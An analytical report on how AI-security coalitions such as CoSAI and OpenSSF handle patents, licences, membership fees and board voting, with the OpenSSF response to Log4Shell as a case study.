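Every company that takes part in a Technical Committee makes a patent promise covering the whole specification, while in CoSAI only companies with a seat on the Project Governing Board (PGB) do. A company with no seat could therefore have engineers working on CoSAI documents for years without giving up its patents on anything its competitors wrote.

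Copyright terms also differ. OASIS's *Notices* (2026) for one Technical Committee's specification generally forbid modifying the document, but anyone may modify a CoSAI guide and publish the result if they credit the source.

OASIS added the covenant because open-source licences do not fully cover specifications. Dave Ings, IBM's representative on the OASIS board, explained in *Open Source. Open Standards* that the leading licences give too few rights to people who write their own version of a contributed program. If Google contributed a program for checking AI models under the Apache License 2.0, for example, a competitor could use and change the program without worrying about Google's patents on it. But if the competitor studied how the program worked and wrote its own from scratch, it might have no patent licence.

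Ings said OASIS's lawyers had worked on a solution for more than six months with lawyers from IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. They wrote a stronger contributor agreement and required the companies on a project's board to make patent promises covering the project's entire specification.

### Signing up contributors and their employers

CoSAI requires a Contributor License Agreement (CLA) for anything more than a minor correction, with separate versions for individuals and their employers. OASIS's *Individual Contributor License Agreement (i-CLA)* covers everything a person submits, now and in the future. Contributors keep ownership of their work and promise that they have the right to license it.

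This promise can be hard for employees to make, because their employers often own what they write. If a bank's engineer fixed a CoSAI tool at work, the engineer would name the bank in the individual agreement, and OASIS would ask the bank to sign the *Entity Contributor License Agreement*. The bank would then license the fix and make its own patent promise.

If the bank refused or never replied, the Open Project Rules would require OASIS and CoSAI to decline the engineer's work. Under the less strict individual form, a project "may choose to decline" it. CoSAI should follow the Rules, since a court might find that the engineer had no right to give the work away. But CoSAI may then have to turn down a useful repair because a legal department is slow.

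Under the individual agreement, OASIS may also permanently keep and share a public record of each contribution, including the contributor's identifying information. The record is useful if a dispute arises years later, but it might deter security researchers who work under pseudonyms from contributing.

OASIS's standard membership terms do not require sponsors to sign the entity agreement, but a sponsor that doesn't sign gets no seat on the PGB, and OASIS does not list it as having made licence commitments. A company's logo on CoSAI's website is therefore not evidence that the company has promised anything about its patents. Anyone relying on such a promise would need to check who sits on the PGB.

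### What the two covenants cover

Contributors make the narrower covenant. They promise not to enforce patents that anyone implementing their contribution would necessarily infringe, to the extent that an approved Project Specification includes that contribution. If an engineer at Cisco wrote the section on storing passwords, Cisco's promise would cover only that section.

Companies on the PGB make the wider covenant, which covers every part of the specification. It protects anyone who benefits from the project's licence, including competitors that never joined CoSAI. But it applies only to products that comply with all the mandatory parts of the specification. OASIS welcomes partial implementations, so a start-up might reasonably build half of a specification first without realising that the wider covenant does not yet protect it.

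Neither covenant takes effect until the board approves a Project Specification. This is a serious limitation for CoSAI, which has mostly published guides and does not appear to have approved a specification. Its documents use the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which expressly excludes patent rights. A company that follows a CoSAI guide may therefore have no protection against patent claims by the companies that wrote it. Users of CoSAI's code are better protected, because the Apache licence includes a patent licence from each contributor.

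### A sponsor with a patent on model signing

Model signing lets users check that nobody has altered an AI model since its developer released it. The developer uses a formula to turn the model's files into a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Users recalculate the fingerprint and check the signature with the matching public key. CoSAI (2026) has published guidance on model signing, and its *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026) describes Open Model Signing as an emerging standard.

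Suppose a company has a patent on a fast way to fingerprint very large models. It sponsors CoSAI, signs the entity agreement and joins the PGB in January. Engineers from another company then write a specification that requires the patented method. The board approves a draft on 1 June and the final Project Specification on 30 June. The sponsor leaves on 1 September.

The sponsor cannot charge companies that comply with the specification, even though it has left and didn't write the relevant section. After a company leaves the board, the wider covenant still covers any draft the board approved more than seven days before the company left. It also covers later maintenance of that specification, but probably not a new version that requires a different patent.

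If the sponsor had left on 5 June, four days after the draft's approval, the wider covenant would not have applied. The sponsor could then have waited for companies to adopt the specification and demanded royalties, much as Dell did. The other sponsors could have removed the patented method before the final vote, but only if they knew about the patent. Participants in a Technical Committee must disclose any patents they know of that might be essential, but the Open Project Rules only request disclosure, so the sponsor could have left without explaining why.

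Who wrote the section also matters. If the sponsor's engineers had contributed the fingerprinting method, the narrower covenant would protect companies that used it as part of the approved specification, no matter when the sponsor left the board. OASIS describes this covenant as irrevocable.

The specification's wording could matter even more. If the specification allowed any secure fingerprint, companies could comply without the sponsor's method, so the patent would not be essential. The sponsor could then charge companies that chose its method, even while sitting on the board. CoSAI could reduce this risk by also asking for patent promises on optional methods, although the standard agreement does not require them.

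If another company accused CoSAI's specification of infringing a patent, the sponsor could suspend its covenant for that company alone. Under a similar rule in the Apache licence, anyone who sues claiming that a program infringes a patent loses the patent licences that came with the program.

The covenant does not mention what happens if the sponsor sells its patent. American courts generally hold patent buyers to existing licences and have treated promises not to sue in much the same way, but an explicit clause would be clearer. No covenant binds a company that has never taken part. OASIS does not search for patents held by such companies, and it acknowledges in its FAQ that no standards organisation can guarantee that its work is free of patent claims.

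### The Linux Foundation's tools

The Linux Foundation offers several ways to handle the same problem. The simplest is the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which the AI Alliance also uses. Linux developers confirm it by adding a line with their name and email address to each change. No lawyer has to sign anything, so it is easy to contribute a single fix.

The certificate contains no separate patent promise, so patent protection depends on the project's licence. It also gives the host no direct evidence that a contributor's employer agreed. In *Consultation on Emerging IP issues and practices in Open Projects*, a draft note to OASIS's advisers, Clark (2021) observed that some people consider the certificate less enforceable than a CLA, and that programmers used to it may be reluctant to sign anything longer. He asked whether the trend towards simpler agreements was a good one or "a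 race to the bottom". Linux Foundation projects that want stronger evidence can use a CLA.

For most shared software, the certificate and the Apache licence are probably enough. The licence covers patents that a contributor's code infringes, alone or in combination with the program the contributor submitted it to. It does not clearly cover a competing program that someone writes from scratch, so groups that write specifications need something more.

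One option is the Community Specification License. The Linux Foundation's *Community Specifications* guide describes a repository that new groups can copy, containing this licence and a set of governance rules. According to SPDX's *Community Spec 1.0*, a company receives the patent rights only if it accepts the licence, for example by including it with its source code.

This licence lets a participant exclude a specific patent from its promise. A company using the template in SWHID's *Notices* identifies the patent and the parts of the specification that would infringe it. The owner of the model-signing patent could therefore exclude it openly, and the group would know to choose another method. That seems better than OASIS's arrangement, which gives a PGB member with the same concern a reason to leave quietly. However, companies might use exclusions to withhold their most valuable patents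 from every specification.

The Joint Development Foundation, the Linux Foundation's specialist host for specifications, lets each working group choose its patent terms from a form. A template from the Trust over IP Foundation's *Working Group Charter* offers these options:

- RAND Royalty-Free, which resembles OASIS's second mode;
- International Mode;
- a mode based on an agreement from the Open Web Foundation, a group that publishes standard contracts for specifications;
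- W3C Mode, named after the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards;
- no patent licence.

The template selects W3C Mode by default. In its own work, W3C aims for standards that anyone can implement without paying royalties. Under its *Patent Policy* (2017), it will not approve a standard if it knows of an essential patent that is unavailable on those terms. When someone discloses such a patent, W3C can ask a special group to investigate, as it did in September 2025 for a protocol that connects web pages to other screens. The group recommended continuing the work, according to CADE's *W3C clears path for continued work on Open Screen Application Protocol*.

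This choice could matter a great deal to companies that follow the Appia Foundation's requirements for trustworthy AI. Before building a product around an Appia working group's work, a company should find out which option that group has chosen.

### Models, data and attack examples

Under its charter, CoSAI uses CC-BY 4.0 for documents and data and the Apache License 2.0 for source code and models. These licences suit a written guide or a program that scans for security flaws, but they work less well for some of the material that AI security researchers most need to share.

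American copyright law protects only human authorship, so it is unclear whether anyone owns a copyright in a model's weights, which a computer produces during training. If nobody does, a developer may be unable to use copyright law to enforce the Apache licence's conditions, such as the duty to keep its notices. The licence's patent terms are uncertain too. A company might release weights under the licence while holding a patent on how it trained them. If running the finished model does not infringe that patent, the licence would not let anyone else use the training method.

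Openly licensed weights also reveal much less than openly licensed source code. A programmer can read source code to see what a program does. Someone with only a model's weights can run and adapt the model, but generally cannot tell what data it was trained on or whether an attacker corrupted that data. The Apache licence does not require the developer to provide this information. CoSAI's work on recording where models come from addresses the problem much more directly.

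The main difficulty with datasets is ownership. Google was giving away its own work when it donated data from its Secure AI Framework, including a map of AI security risks, according to OASIS's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). But a researcher who wanted to donate a million web pages collected to study data poisoning would need permission under OASIS's contributor agreement from the owners of any original work in the collection. As the AI Alliance points out, data on the public internet rarely comes with a licence.

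The AI Alliance uses a different licence for data, the Community Data License Agreement, which was written for datasets. OASIS allows Open Projects to use it, and CoSAI could adopt it if its board approved by a Special Majority Vote. But the wider patent covenant does not apply to repositories under this licence. No licence would give a researcher rights to other people's web pages or remove privacy duties towards people who appear in the data. Those duties could be awkward to meet because OASIS does not allow projects to delete contributions.

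Some material is hard to classify as either a document or code. In February 2026, Cisco donated Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules that AI coding agents read and follow. OASIS's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026) explains that the rules use markdown, a simple text format. Such a rule reads like a document but controls a computer much as code does. If CoSAI treated the rules as documents, they would fall under CC-BY 4.0, which provides no patent licence, whereas the Apache licence for code does. Clark noticed this problem in 2021, writing that OASIS may have expected a clearer distinction between text and instructions for machines.

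Attack examples combine several of these difficulties. A useful collection might contain prompts that made a model ignore its safeguards, and the model's replies. A customer may have written some prompts, another AI may have generated others, and the replies may include private information. Even if CoSAI obtained every necessary permission, the licence would give an attacker the same right to use the collection as a company testing its defences.

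CoSAI cannot fix this by adding a clause that permits only defensive use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that forbid particular uses, and every licence on OASIS's list allows use for any purpose. OASIS could add licences to the list, but its rules provide only for "widely-used free and open source licenses". The AI Alliance can make an exception for safety concerns, but keeping dangerous material from criminals requires control over who receives it.

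### Whether the terms suit security work

The strongest argument for these terms is that security measures often need wide adoption. Model signing is of little use if few developers sign their models and few customers check the signatures. Companies are more likely to adopt a method if they can use it for free, under a licence their lawyers already know. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* adds that defenders need tools they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. An open licence lets them do all of this without asking the developer, which is particularly useful during an attack.

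The licences are also hard to revoke, so a sponsor that left CoSAI after a dispute could not stop others from using the code it had contributed. Ings noted that governments often want an approved standard before they buy a product, and Clark explained that OASIS must provide patent assurances when it submits work to international bodies. A looser arrangement would make those submissions harder.

This permanence is a drawback if a project publishes something dangerous. If researchers discovered a month after release that a model could plan serious cyberattacks, the developer could stop distributing it but could not cancel the licences of people who already had it. A licence that banned misuse would not retrieve their copies either, but it might give the developer grounds to sue a company that kept using the model for a forbidden purpose.

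The terms therefore suit a signing specification much better than a powerful model or a collection of working attacks. For the specification, CoSAI's main weakness is that its patent promises start too late, which it could fix by approving a Project Specification for any guide that many companies will have to implement. For attack examples, it could publish the method for testing a defence under an open licence and leave the most harmful examples with the companies that found them. This would make the results harder for other researchers to check, but CoSAI would avoid giving everyone permanent permission to use those attacks.

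## Who may join, who pays and who votes

An open licence lets anyone use what a coalition publishes, but it gives them no say in its decisions. "Open" can refer to who may read the work, who may contribute to it or who may vote on it. The Linux Foundation and OASIS let almost anyone read and contribute, but reserve most votes for organisations that pay.

### Reading and contributing

CoSAI's technical discussions are public because OASIS requires Open Projects to hold them on tools that everyone can see. Outsiders who sign the contributor agreement can contribute too.

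OASIS also makes it fairly easy to follow how the board reaches decisions. CoSAI must publish a note of each meeting's outcome and should schedule meetings so that as many contributors as possible can attend.

Linux Foundation funds can be more private. OSERA, for example, pays to patch software that banks depend on. Under the charter in the Linux Foundation's *OSERA Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which took effect in July 2026, its governing board meets in private unless it decides otherwise. OpenSSF's *Organizational Structure Overview* leaves unclear whether outsiders can attend board meetings, though OpenSSF's technical council generally meets in public.

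### Open membership and the law on exclusion

The Linux Foundation's antitrust policy requires the foundation to offer membership on reasonable terms to everyone who meets the qualifications in its bylaws. The foundation should not reject a qualified applicant for an anticompetitive purpose, or just to deny the applicant the benefits of joining. It must also offer members' reports and other materials to outsiders on reasonable terms if withholding them would put the outsiders at a significant disadvantage.

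These clauses respond to a long line of cases about competitors who excluded others from something useful. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), more than 1,200 newspapers shared news through an association that barred them from passing it to non-members. Its bylaws also let members make joining much harder for their direct competitors. The Supreme Court held that these rules violated the Sherman Act.

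The modern test comes from *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Northwest was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. In 1978 its members voted to expel Pacific Stationery without a hearing or explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse at the same prices as members, but it lost its share of the profits. Pacific argued that the expulsion was a group boycott, which courts should condemn without examining its effects.

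The Supreme Court disagreed. It said courts should presume that an expulsion harmed competition only if the group had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed. Otherwise, the expelled company had to show the harm. The lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion was lawful.

This test therefore poses little risk to a coalition that publishes free guides, since a company it rejected could still read them. An exchange of confidential incident reports would face more risk. If most frontier developers belonged and the reports were available nowhere else, a rejected developer could argue that it needed them to secure its products.

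A coalition may still set conditions for joining. OSERA's charter allows its board to exclude a company on reasonable grounds that it applies equally to all members. An incident exchange under such a charter could probably require every member to store reports on secure systems and let an auditor check compliance. It would have more trouble defending a condition that only one applicant failed.

### Sanctions

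Governments can also bar people whom a project's developers would accept. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen people from the list of maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Most of them had Russian email addresses. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said those removed could return if they provided enough documentation.

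James Bottomley, another kernel developer, later apologised for how the project had handled the removals and summarised the legal advice behind them. People could not remain listed as maintainers if their employer was on the US Treasury's sanctions list or was owned by a company on it. He said the project could not ignore American law because much of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States.

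The people removed could still download and change Linux, because sanctions did not cancel its licence, but they lost their formal role in deciding which changes went into the official version. The Linux Foundation's promise of open membership gives them little help, since the foundation is an American corporation and must obey the same sanctions.

Export controls raise a related problem. The United States put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, restricting the American technology that companies may send it without a licence. Huawei nevertheless has a representative on CoSAI's board and is a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation. The restrictions generally do not apply to published information, and some standards work is separately exempt. Unpublished details of an attack on an American model might not qualify for either exception, so an exchange handling them would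 have to check its members' legal status much more carefully than a project that works in public.

### What a vote costs

The table shows annual prices from the hosts' fee schedules. The OpenSSF prices are from December 2025, and the others are from 2026. The prices for the Agentic AI Foundation and OpenSSF apply to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Body and tier | Annual price | Seats |
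|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation, Platinum | $500,000 | One board seat |
| Linux Foundation, Gold | $100,000 | Shared (three in 2016) |
| Linux Foundation, Silver | $5,000 to $20,000 | Shared (one in 2016) |
| Agentic AI Foundation, Platinum | $350,000 | One board seat; no more than eight members |
| Agentic AI Foundation, Gold | $200,000 | One shared board seat |
| Agentic AI Foundation, Silver | $5,000 to $75,000 | None on the board |
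| OpenSSF, Premier | $250,000 | One board seat |
| OpenSSF, General | $5,000 to $50,000 | One board seat per ten members, up to three |
| CoSAI, Premier | $70,000 | One board vote and one technical committee seat |
| CoSAI, General | $2,600 to $31,500 | One board vote |
| CoSAI, academic and some nonprofit or government bodies | $1,300 | One board vote |

The Linux Foundation bodies also have free Associate tiers for nonprofits and government agencies. Associates in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* programme have no vote. OpenSSF Associates have slightly more say, because the OpenSSF board appoints one representative for all of them.

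Platinum membership in the Linux Foundation gives a company influence over the foundation as well as the projects it hosts. When Facebook upgraded to Platinum, its head of open source joined the foundation's board, according to ITPro's *Facebook becomes a top-tier Linux Foundation member*.

The Agentic AI Foundation has the most restrictive top tier. It marks Platinum membership as "Not Available" because all eight places are taken. To get a guaranteed seat, Meta would have to wait for a Platinum member to leave or for the foundation to raise the limit. This doesn't clearly breach the open-membership clauses, since Meta could still join as a Gold member, but it would then have to compete with the other Gold members for their one seat.

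Members' votes don't match their fees very well there either. In February 2026 Nalley named 18 new Gold members, including JPMorgan Chase, Lenovo and Huawei. At the existing-member price, they would together pay $3.6 million a year, compared with $2.8 million from the eight Platinum members. Yet the Platinum members had eight of the board's nine seats. A Gold member pays more than half the Platinum price for a small share of one vote, so presumably most Gold members joined for reasons other than voting power.

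CoSAI charges much less and gives each sponsor one board vote, whatever it pays. A start-up with nine employees pays $2,600 and Google pays $70,000 for the same vote, according to CoSAI's *Join Us* page. The fees match those in OASIS Open's standard membership agreement for Open Projects (OASIS Open, 2025). According to OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project*, a Premier Sponsor gets more publicity for the extra money and, with the board's approval, can direct up to $20,000 of its dues to a service of its choice.

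### Counting the votes at CoSAI

On 23 November 2026, CoSAI's *Leadership Team* page listed 44 organisations on the Project Governing Board (PGB), nine of them Premier Sponsors. The list included Anthropic and OpenAI. The Technical Steering Committee (TSC) also has one vote, for a total of 45 if every listed organisation is currently eligible to vote.

The 44 members are all companies except for four universities, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and the nonprofit CyberPeace. These six have about 13% of the votes. A Project Specification needs 30 votes in favour and fails if 12 members vote against it, so the six could not block one without help from companies.

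Many of the remaining seats belong to small firms that sell AI security products. One of them, Harden, offers controls for coding agents, which is close to the subject of CoSAI's agents workstream. Small firms may know more about attacks on AI systems than anyone else on the board, but they also benefit when official guidance recommends the kind of product they sell. Equal votes stop Google from outvoting them by paying more, but do not prevent a bias that most sponsors share.

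IBM, a Premier Sponsor, and Red Hat, which IBM owns, have separate seats, so one corporate group has two votes. OSERA's charter would let only one of them appoint a board representative. Two votes out of 45 make little difference, but a company that owned several eligible businesses could gain more votes if OASIS did not treat them as one sponsor.

The TSC gives larger sponsors a greater advantage. Under CoSAI's *TSC WS Governance* document, each Premier Sponsor and each Founding Sponsor chooses one member. The PGB fills at least two other seats, but no more than one per workstream, with people from outside the sponsors.

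CoSAI does not list the TSC's members alongside the board's, but these rules allow an estimate. In 2024, Adkins and Venables named 13 founding members besides Google. Two of these 14 companies, Chainguard and Wiz, were no longer on the board in November 2026. Of the remaining 12, five were also Premier Sponsors. The other seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, Intel and OpenAI.

Adding those seven to the nine Premier Sponsors gives 16 sponsor seats. With four workstreams, non-sponsors can have between two and four seats. Their share is between 11% (two of 18) and 20% (four of 20). If CoSAI has given seats to any other sponsors, the non-sponsor share is smaller.

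CoSAI formed the TSC in October 2024, and in March 2025 its board voted unanimously to invite OWASP, a nonprofit known for its free guidance on software security. According to *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (van der Veer, 2025), OWASP would be the first non-sponsor on the committee. The committee therefore had no non-sponsors for at least five months, whereas the current rules require two.

Under these categories, a university that pays $1,300 becomes a sponsor and gets a board vote, but it has no guaranteed seat on the TSC and does not appear to qualify for a non-sponsor seat. If it pays nothing, it could qualify for a non-sponsor seat but would have no board vote of its own. Paying is not obviously the better choice, because a researcher may value influence over drafts more than one vote in 45 on the finished text.

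Some of CoSAI's board members are also directors of its host, OASIS Open. In September 2025 OASIS's *Board of Directors* included Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Sarah Liang of EY and Daniel Rohrer of Nvidia, all of whom now represent their companies on CoSAI's board. Omar Santos, CoSAI's co-chair, is also an OASIS director. If a contributor's appeal against CoSAI's board reached OASIS's directors, the contributor would want to know whether these four would recuse themselves.

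### The Linux Foundation's 2016 board change

Until January 2016, individuals could pay $99 a year to join the Linux Foundation and help elect two of its 16 directors. Platinum members chose ten, Gold three and Silver one, according to Softpedia's *The Linux Foundation No Longer Allows Community Representation*.

The foundation then removed individual members' right to elect anyone. It had also renamed them "supporters" and dropped the promise that they could vote and stand for election. Matthew Garrett, an open-source programmer, published a comparison of the old and new bylaws, according to LWN's *Garrett* (2016). The new bylaws still allowed at-large directors but no longer required them.

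The timing of the change made people suspicious because Karen Sandler, who led the Software Freedom Conservancy, had announced in September 2015 that she would stand for one of the seats. Her organisation was funding a lawsuit that accused VMware, a member of the Linux Foundation, of violating the Linux licence. Garrett speculated that this lawsuit led to the change, but he had no direct evidence of the board's motives.

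Jim Zemlin, the foundation's leader, replied that neither the directors nor the ratio of corporate to community directors had changed. He said the foundation wanted to recruit community directors in the same way as other leading organisations, according to LWN's *Zemlin on the Linux Foundation's by-law changes* (2016).

His reply missed the main objection. An elected director can criticise the board and still keep the seat if the voters approve, but a director whom the board selects has good reason to be more careful, even if both come from the same community. The Register (2016) concluded that the change put the foundation more firmly under its corporate members' control.

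Garrett had noted that a representative of the Technical Advisory Board, a group of Linux developers, still had a seat on the board. Linux developers therefore kept some representation, but users and developers of other software lost the only seats they could vote for. Some press reports overstated the change, including CIO's *Why did Linux Foundation cut independent board seats*, which claimed that corporate members now selected the entire board.

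The individuals could not stop the foundation from removing their vote, because they had no vote on the bylaws. A new coalition that wants its outside seats to survive a disagreement with its sponsors should require the outsiders' consent before anyone can abolish those seats.

### What studies of OpenStack found

OpenStack, a set of open-source programs for running cloud data centres, is a good test of whether board seats for individual members' representatives limit corporate influence. Its foundation originally let individual members elect a third of the directors, a much larger share than individuals ever had at the Linux Foundation.

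*Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (Zhang et al., 2022) adapted a measure of market dominance from economics and applied it to companies' contributions across successive versions of OpenStack. One company dominated development at some point in more than 73% of the repositories, and about a quarter of the companies in each version dominated at least one repository. Projects with a dominant company were significantly less likely to survive.

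The last result does not prove that dominance causes projects to fail. In one pattern the researchers identified, a "last remaining" company comes to dominate because everyone else has left, so the decline may have come first. But the evidence that dominance is common is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that a balanced board does not lead companies to share the work evenly. A company can gain control of a program by employing most of the people who write it.

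*Turnover of Companies in OpenStack*, by Zhang and several of the same researchers, followed companies through 18 versions. About 12% of the companies contributing to each version had stopped contributing by the next. In a survey, developers most often attributed departures to the companies' own circumstances, such as having met their goals or failed to meet them.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has also had some turnover. It named Snyk and Zscaler as Premier Sponsors in February 2026, but neither was on the board list in November. The OpenStack results apply to CoSAI only loosely, because they measure changes to code and CoSAI's contributors mostly write guides. Counting who writes CoSAI's drafts would still be useful, since the list of voters may not show much about that.

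### Is it pay-to-play?

Critics of foundations often call this system "pay-to-play", meaning that companies buy influence over work that others do for free. In 2016, one reader of The Register complained that he had lost a vote and received a free email address in exchange.

Defenders reply that the payments fund work everyone can use. OASIS has to pay staff to run CoSAI's ballots and keep its records, and those who pay nothing get the finished guide on the same terms as sponsors. Companies would probably pay less if they had no say in how the coalition spent their money. This is a good argument for letting sponsors control the budget, but a much weaker one for letting them control what a safety guide recommends.

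The usual claim that technical decisions are separate from paid membership is largely true of MCP. It is less true of the Agentic AI Foundation's admissions and CoSAI's official releases, where paying members hold most of the votes.

The other common reply is that dissatisfied contributors can copy the work and leave, which programmers call forking. The threat of a stronger rival version of a guide gives CoSAI's sponsors some reason to compromise, but most customers would probably follow the version with CoSAI's name. Forking would help even less with a confidential exchange, because a group that left could not take other companies' reports with it.

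This criticism applies more to the Agentic AI Foundation than to CoSAI, where low fees and equal votes make it hard for one rich company to buy control of the board.

### Who has no vote

No government body had a seat on CoSAI's board in November 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation admits government agencies only as Associates, which can attend events and join discussions but cannot vote on matters such as the budget or new projects. It added 12 Associates in the spring of 2026, as national laboratories, agencies and universities were joining, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

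CyberPeace, a nonprofit that promotes online safety, is the only civil society group on CoSAI's board. The board has no consumer organisation, trade union or group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its academics are mostly computer security researchers, who can judge whether a defence works but do not represent the people it is supposed to protect.

Public representation matters little for much of CoSAI's work. A consumer group would have little to add to a technical decision such as choosing a format for signing models. Representation matters more when a decision involves how much risk is acceptable. Suppose CoSAI considered advising developers not to release a model until it had passed a test for help with cyberattacks. Developers would bear the cost of a delay, while hospitals and their patients would bear much of the harm from an early release. Yet the developers would vote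 on a draft that hospitals could only comment on.

There are reasonable objections to giving governments votes. An agency that regulates AI companies might not want to share responsibility for the industry's guidance, and companies might cite its vote as evidence of official approval. Under OASIS's rules, CoSAI's board can create non-voting seats for experts, which would let an agency speak without approving the result.

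Other public-interest groups could join and vote fairly cheaply. The $1,300 rate is listed for trade associations but not campaign groups, so a small charity might have to pay $2,600. If 16 charities with fewer than ten employees each joined CoSAI, they could block a Project Specification by themselves. Together they would pay at most $41,600, less than one Premier Sponsor pays. A company could also fund friendly charities to block a specification, so CoSAI would need to know who was paying their dues. Genuine charities would spend more on staff who could attend the meetings and understand the drafts well enough to vote on them than on dues.

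## OpenSSF and the response to Log4Shell

Membership rules determine who may vote on a coalition's work but don't make anyone pay for it. Companies came under unusual pressure to pay in December 2021, when a flaw in the free software Log4j exposed businesses and governments worldwide to attack. Much of the response went through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and OpenSSF's record gives some idea of what AI companies could expect from a similar effort.

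### A flaw in a logging library

Log4j is a library, meaning ready-made code that programmers add to their own programs. It records events such as logins and errors in software written in Java. A small group of volunteers maintained it at the Apache Software Foundation, another host of open-source projects.

The flaw, nicknamed Log4Shell, came from a feature that most users did not need. If the text Log4j was recording contained a certain kind of instruction, Log4j carried out the instruction instead of just writing it down. An attack usually took four steps:

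1. The attacker typed an instruction containing the address of their own server into something the program would log, such as a username box.
2. The program passed the text to Log4j.
3. Log4j contacted the attacker's server, which supplied malicious code.
4. The program ran the code, giving the attacker control.

The attacker often needed no password. On some servers for the game Minecraft, a line typed into the chat was enough.

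Installing a corrected version was fairly simple, but finding every copy of Log4j was much harder. Many companies had Log4j only because it was inside a component of a product they had bought, and they had no list of what the product contained. Open-source code makes up roughly 70% to 90% of a typical set of software, according to OpenSSF's *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022).

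### Why the response went to OpenSSF

The Linux Foundation created OpenSSF in 2020 as a forum for companies to improve open-source security together. Log4j belonged to Apache, so the Linux Foundation was not the obvious organisation to lead the response to Log4Shell. But thousands of other libraries could have had a similar vulnerability, and OpenSSF already worked on security across open-source projects.

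OpenSSF also had money and staff. In October 2021, two months before Log4Shell became public, its host, the Linux Foundation (2021), announced $10 million in new commitments to OpenSSF from companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and appointed Brian Behlendorf as its general manager. The White House already knew the Linux Foundation from working with it on an earlier programme, the Core Infrastructure Initiative.

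A governing board made up mostly of paying members' representatives runs OpenSSF, and a Technical Advisory Council oversees its technical work. In 2022 the council had seven members, all employed by companies, according to OpenSSF's *2022 Annual Report* (2022). The council kept its authority over any new technical work OpenSSF took on after Log4Shell, so executives who promised money at a summit could not start an OpenSSF software project by themselves.

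### The Mobilization Plan

On 13 January 2022 the White House brought together technology companies, open-source foundations and federal agencies. They discussed how to prevent flaws, find and fix them, and get the fixes to users faster. A few dozen experts then spent several weeks turning these aims into ten "streams" of work. OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation presented the resulting Mobilization Plan on 12 May to government officials and more than 90 executives from 37 companies.

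The budgets came to $68.4 million for the first year and $79.5 million for the second, a total the organisers rounded to $150 million. OpenSSF allowed for an error of 50% in either direction, so the work might have cost between about $74 million and $222 million. The total also appears to omit a one-time $10 million push on digital signatures, and one stream had no second-year budget yet.

Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged over $30 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2022). That was about a fifth of the $150 million target, and much of it was not cash. Behlendorf explained in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that the companies had expected OpenSSF to develop and test its ideas first. He described the target as "true north", a direction to aim for.

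Aeva Black, who led open-source security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that the pledges had "not materialized at the amount promised". David Nalley of Amazon Web Services (AWS) replied that Amazon was investing more than it had just after Log4Shell. Neither gave a total for what the six companies had paid.

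ChatGPT appeared six months after the plan, and Black said that several of the companies also soon began moving developers from open-source security to AI. Microsoft did not dispute this but said it remained deeply involved, and Google said it still invested substantially.

### What happened to the ten streams

OpenSSF mostly reported its progress by working group, so any match between the streams and their results is approximate. The budgets below cover both years.

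| Stream | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training for developers | $8 million | Free courses continued; some larger proposals still lacked funding in 2023 |
| Public dashboard of risks | $7.4 million | Still a prototype in 2023; Scorecard covers part of the job |
| Digital signatures | $17 million | Continued through Sigstore |
| Safer programming languages | $7.5 million | Help for selected projects; some rewritten programs found few users |
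| Incident response team | $5.8 million | Still a proposal in August 2023 |
| Scanning for new flaws | $26 million | Alpha-Omega took on part of it |
| Yearly code audits | $53 million | Continued on a much smaller scale |
| Data on which software is critical | $3.9 million | Continued through Harvard's census and OpenSSF's own scoring |
| Lists of software components | $3.2 million, first year only | OpenSSF paid to update a widely used library |
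| Security of package repositories | $16.2 million | Several large repositories adopted new protections |

The package repositories from which programmers download libraries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, did particularly well. A new rule at one of them can protect thousands of projects at once. PyPI learned from npm's experience before requiring a second proof of identity at login. Attackers had often stolen long-lived passwords from the systems that build and release software. In 2025 OpenSSF worked with npm and two other repositories on "trusted publishing", which removes those passwords.

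The audits fell furthest short of the plan, which called for reviews of 50 critical projects in the first year and 200 each year after that. In 2022 the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges audits, completed or started eight security reviews with money from OpenSSF and Google. These reviews still led to useful repairs, including fixes for nine serious flaws.

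Rewriting old programs in safer languages ran into a different problem, which was getting the new versions adopted. Languages such as Rust prevent many common memory errors that attackers exploit in programs written in C. OpenSSF supported two Rust projects in 2023, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Update Q4 2023* (2023). But Nalley said that many of the packages his team had tried to rewrite were not widely adopted. When the team offered Linux distributors a new version of sudo, which controls administrator access, the distributors said it depended on too many other packages, and the team had to redo it.

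The incident response team is the most worrying omission. OpenSSF wanted 30 to 40 experts who could help an overwhelmed project at short notice, often full time for days or weeks. The team would have cost $2.75 million in the first year, less than any other stream except the one on data. Yet it was still only "proposed" in OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023), and Cybersecurity Dive did not mention such a team when it reviewed the programme's achievements two years later.

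Money was probably not the only obstacle. The experts would also have needed their employers' permission to drop other work and keep what they learned confidential. In an emergency like Log4Shell, an employer would want its best security engineers fixing its own systems.

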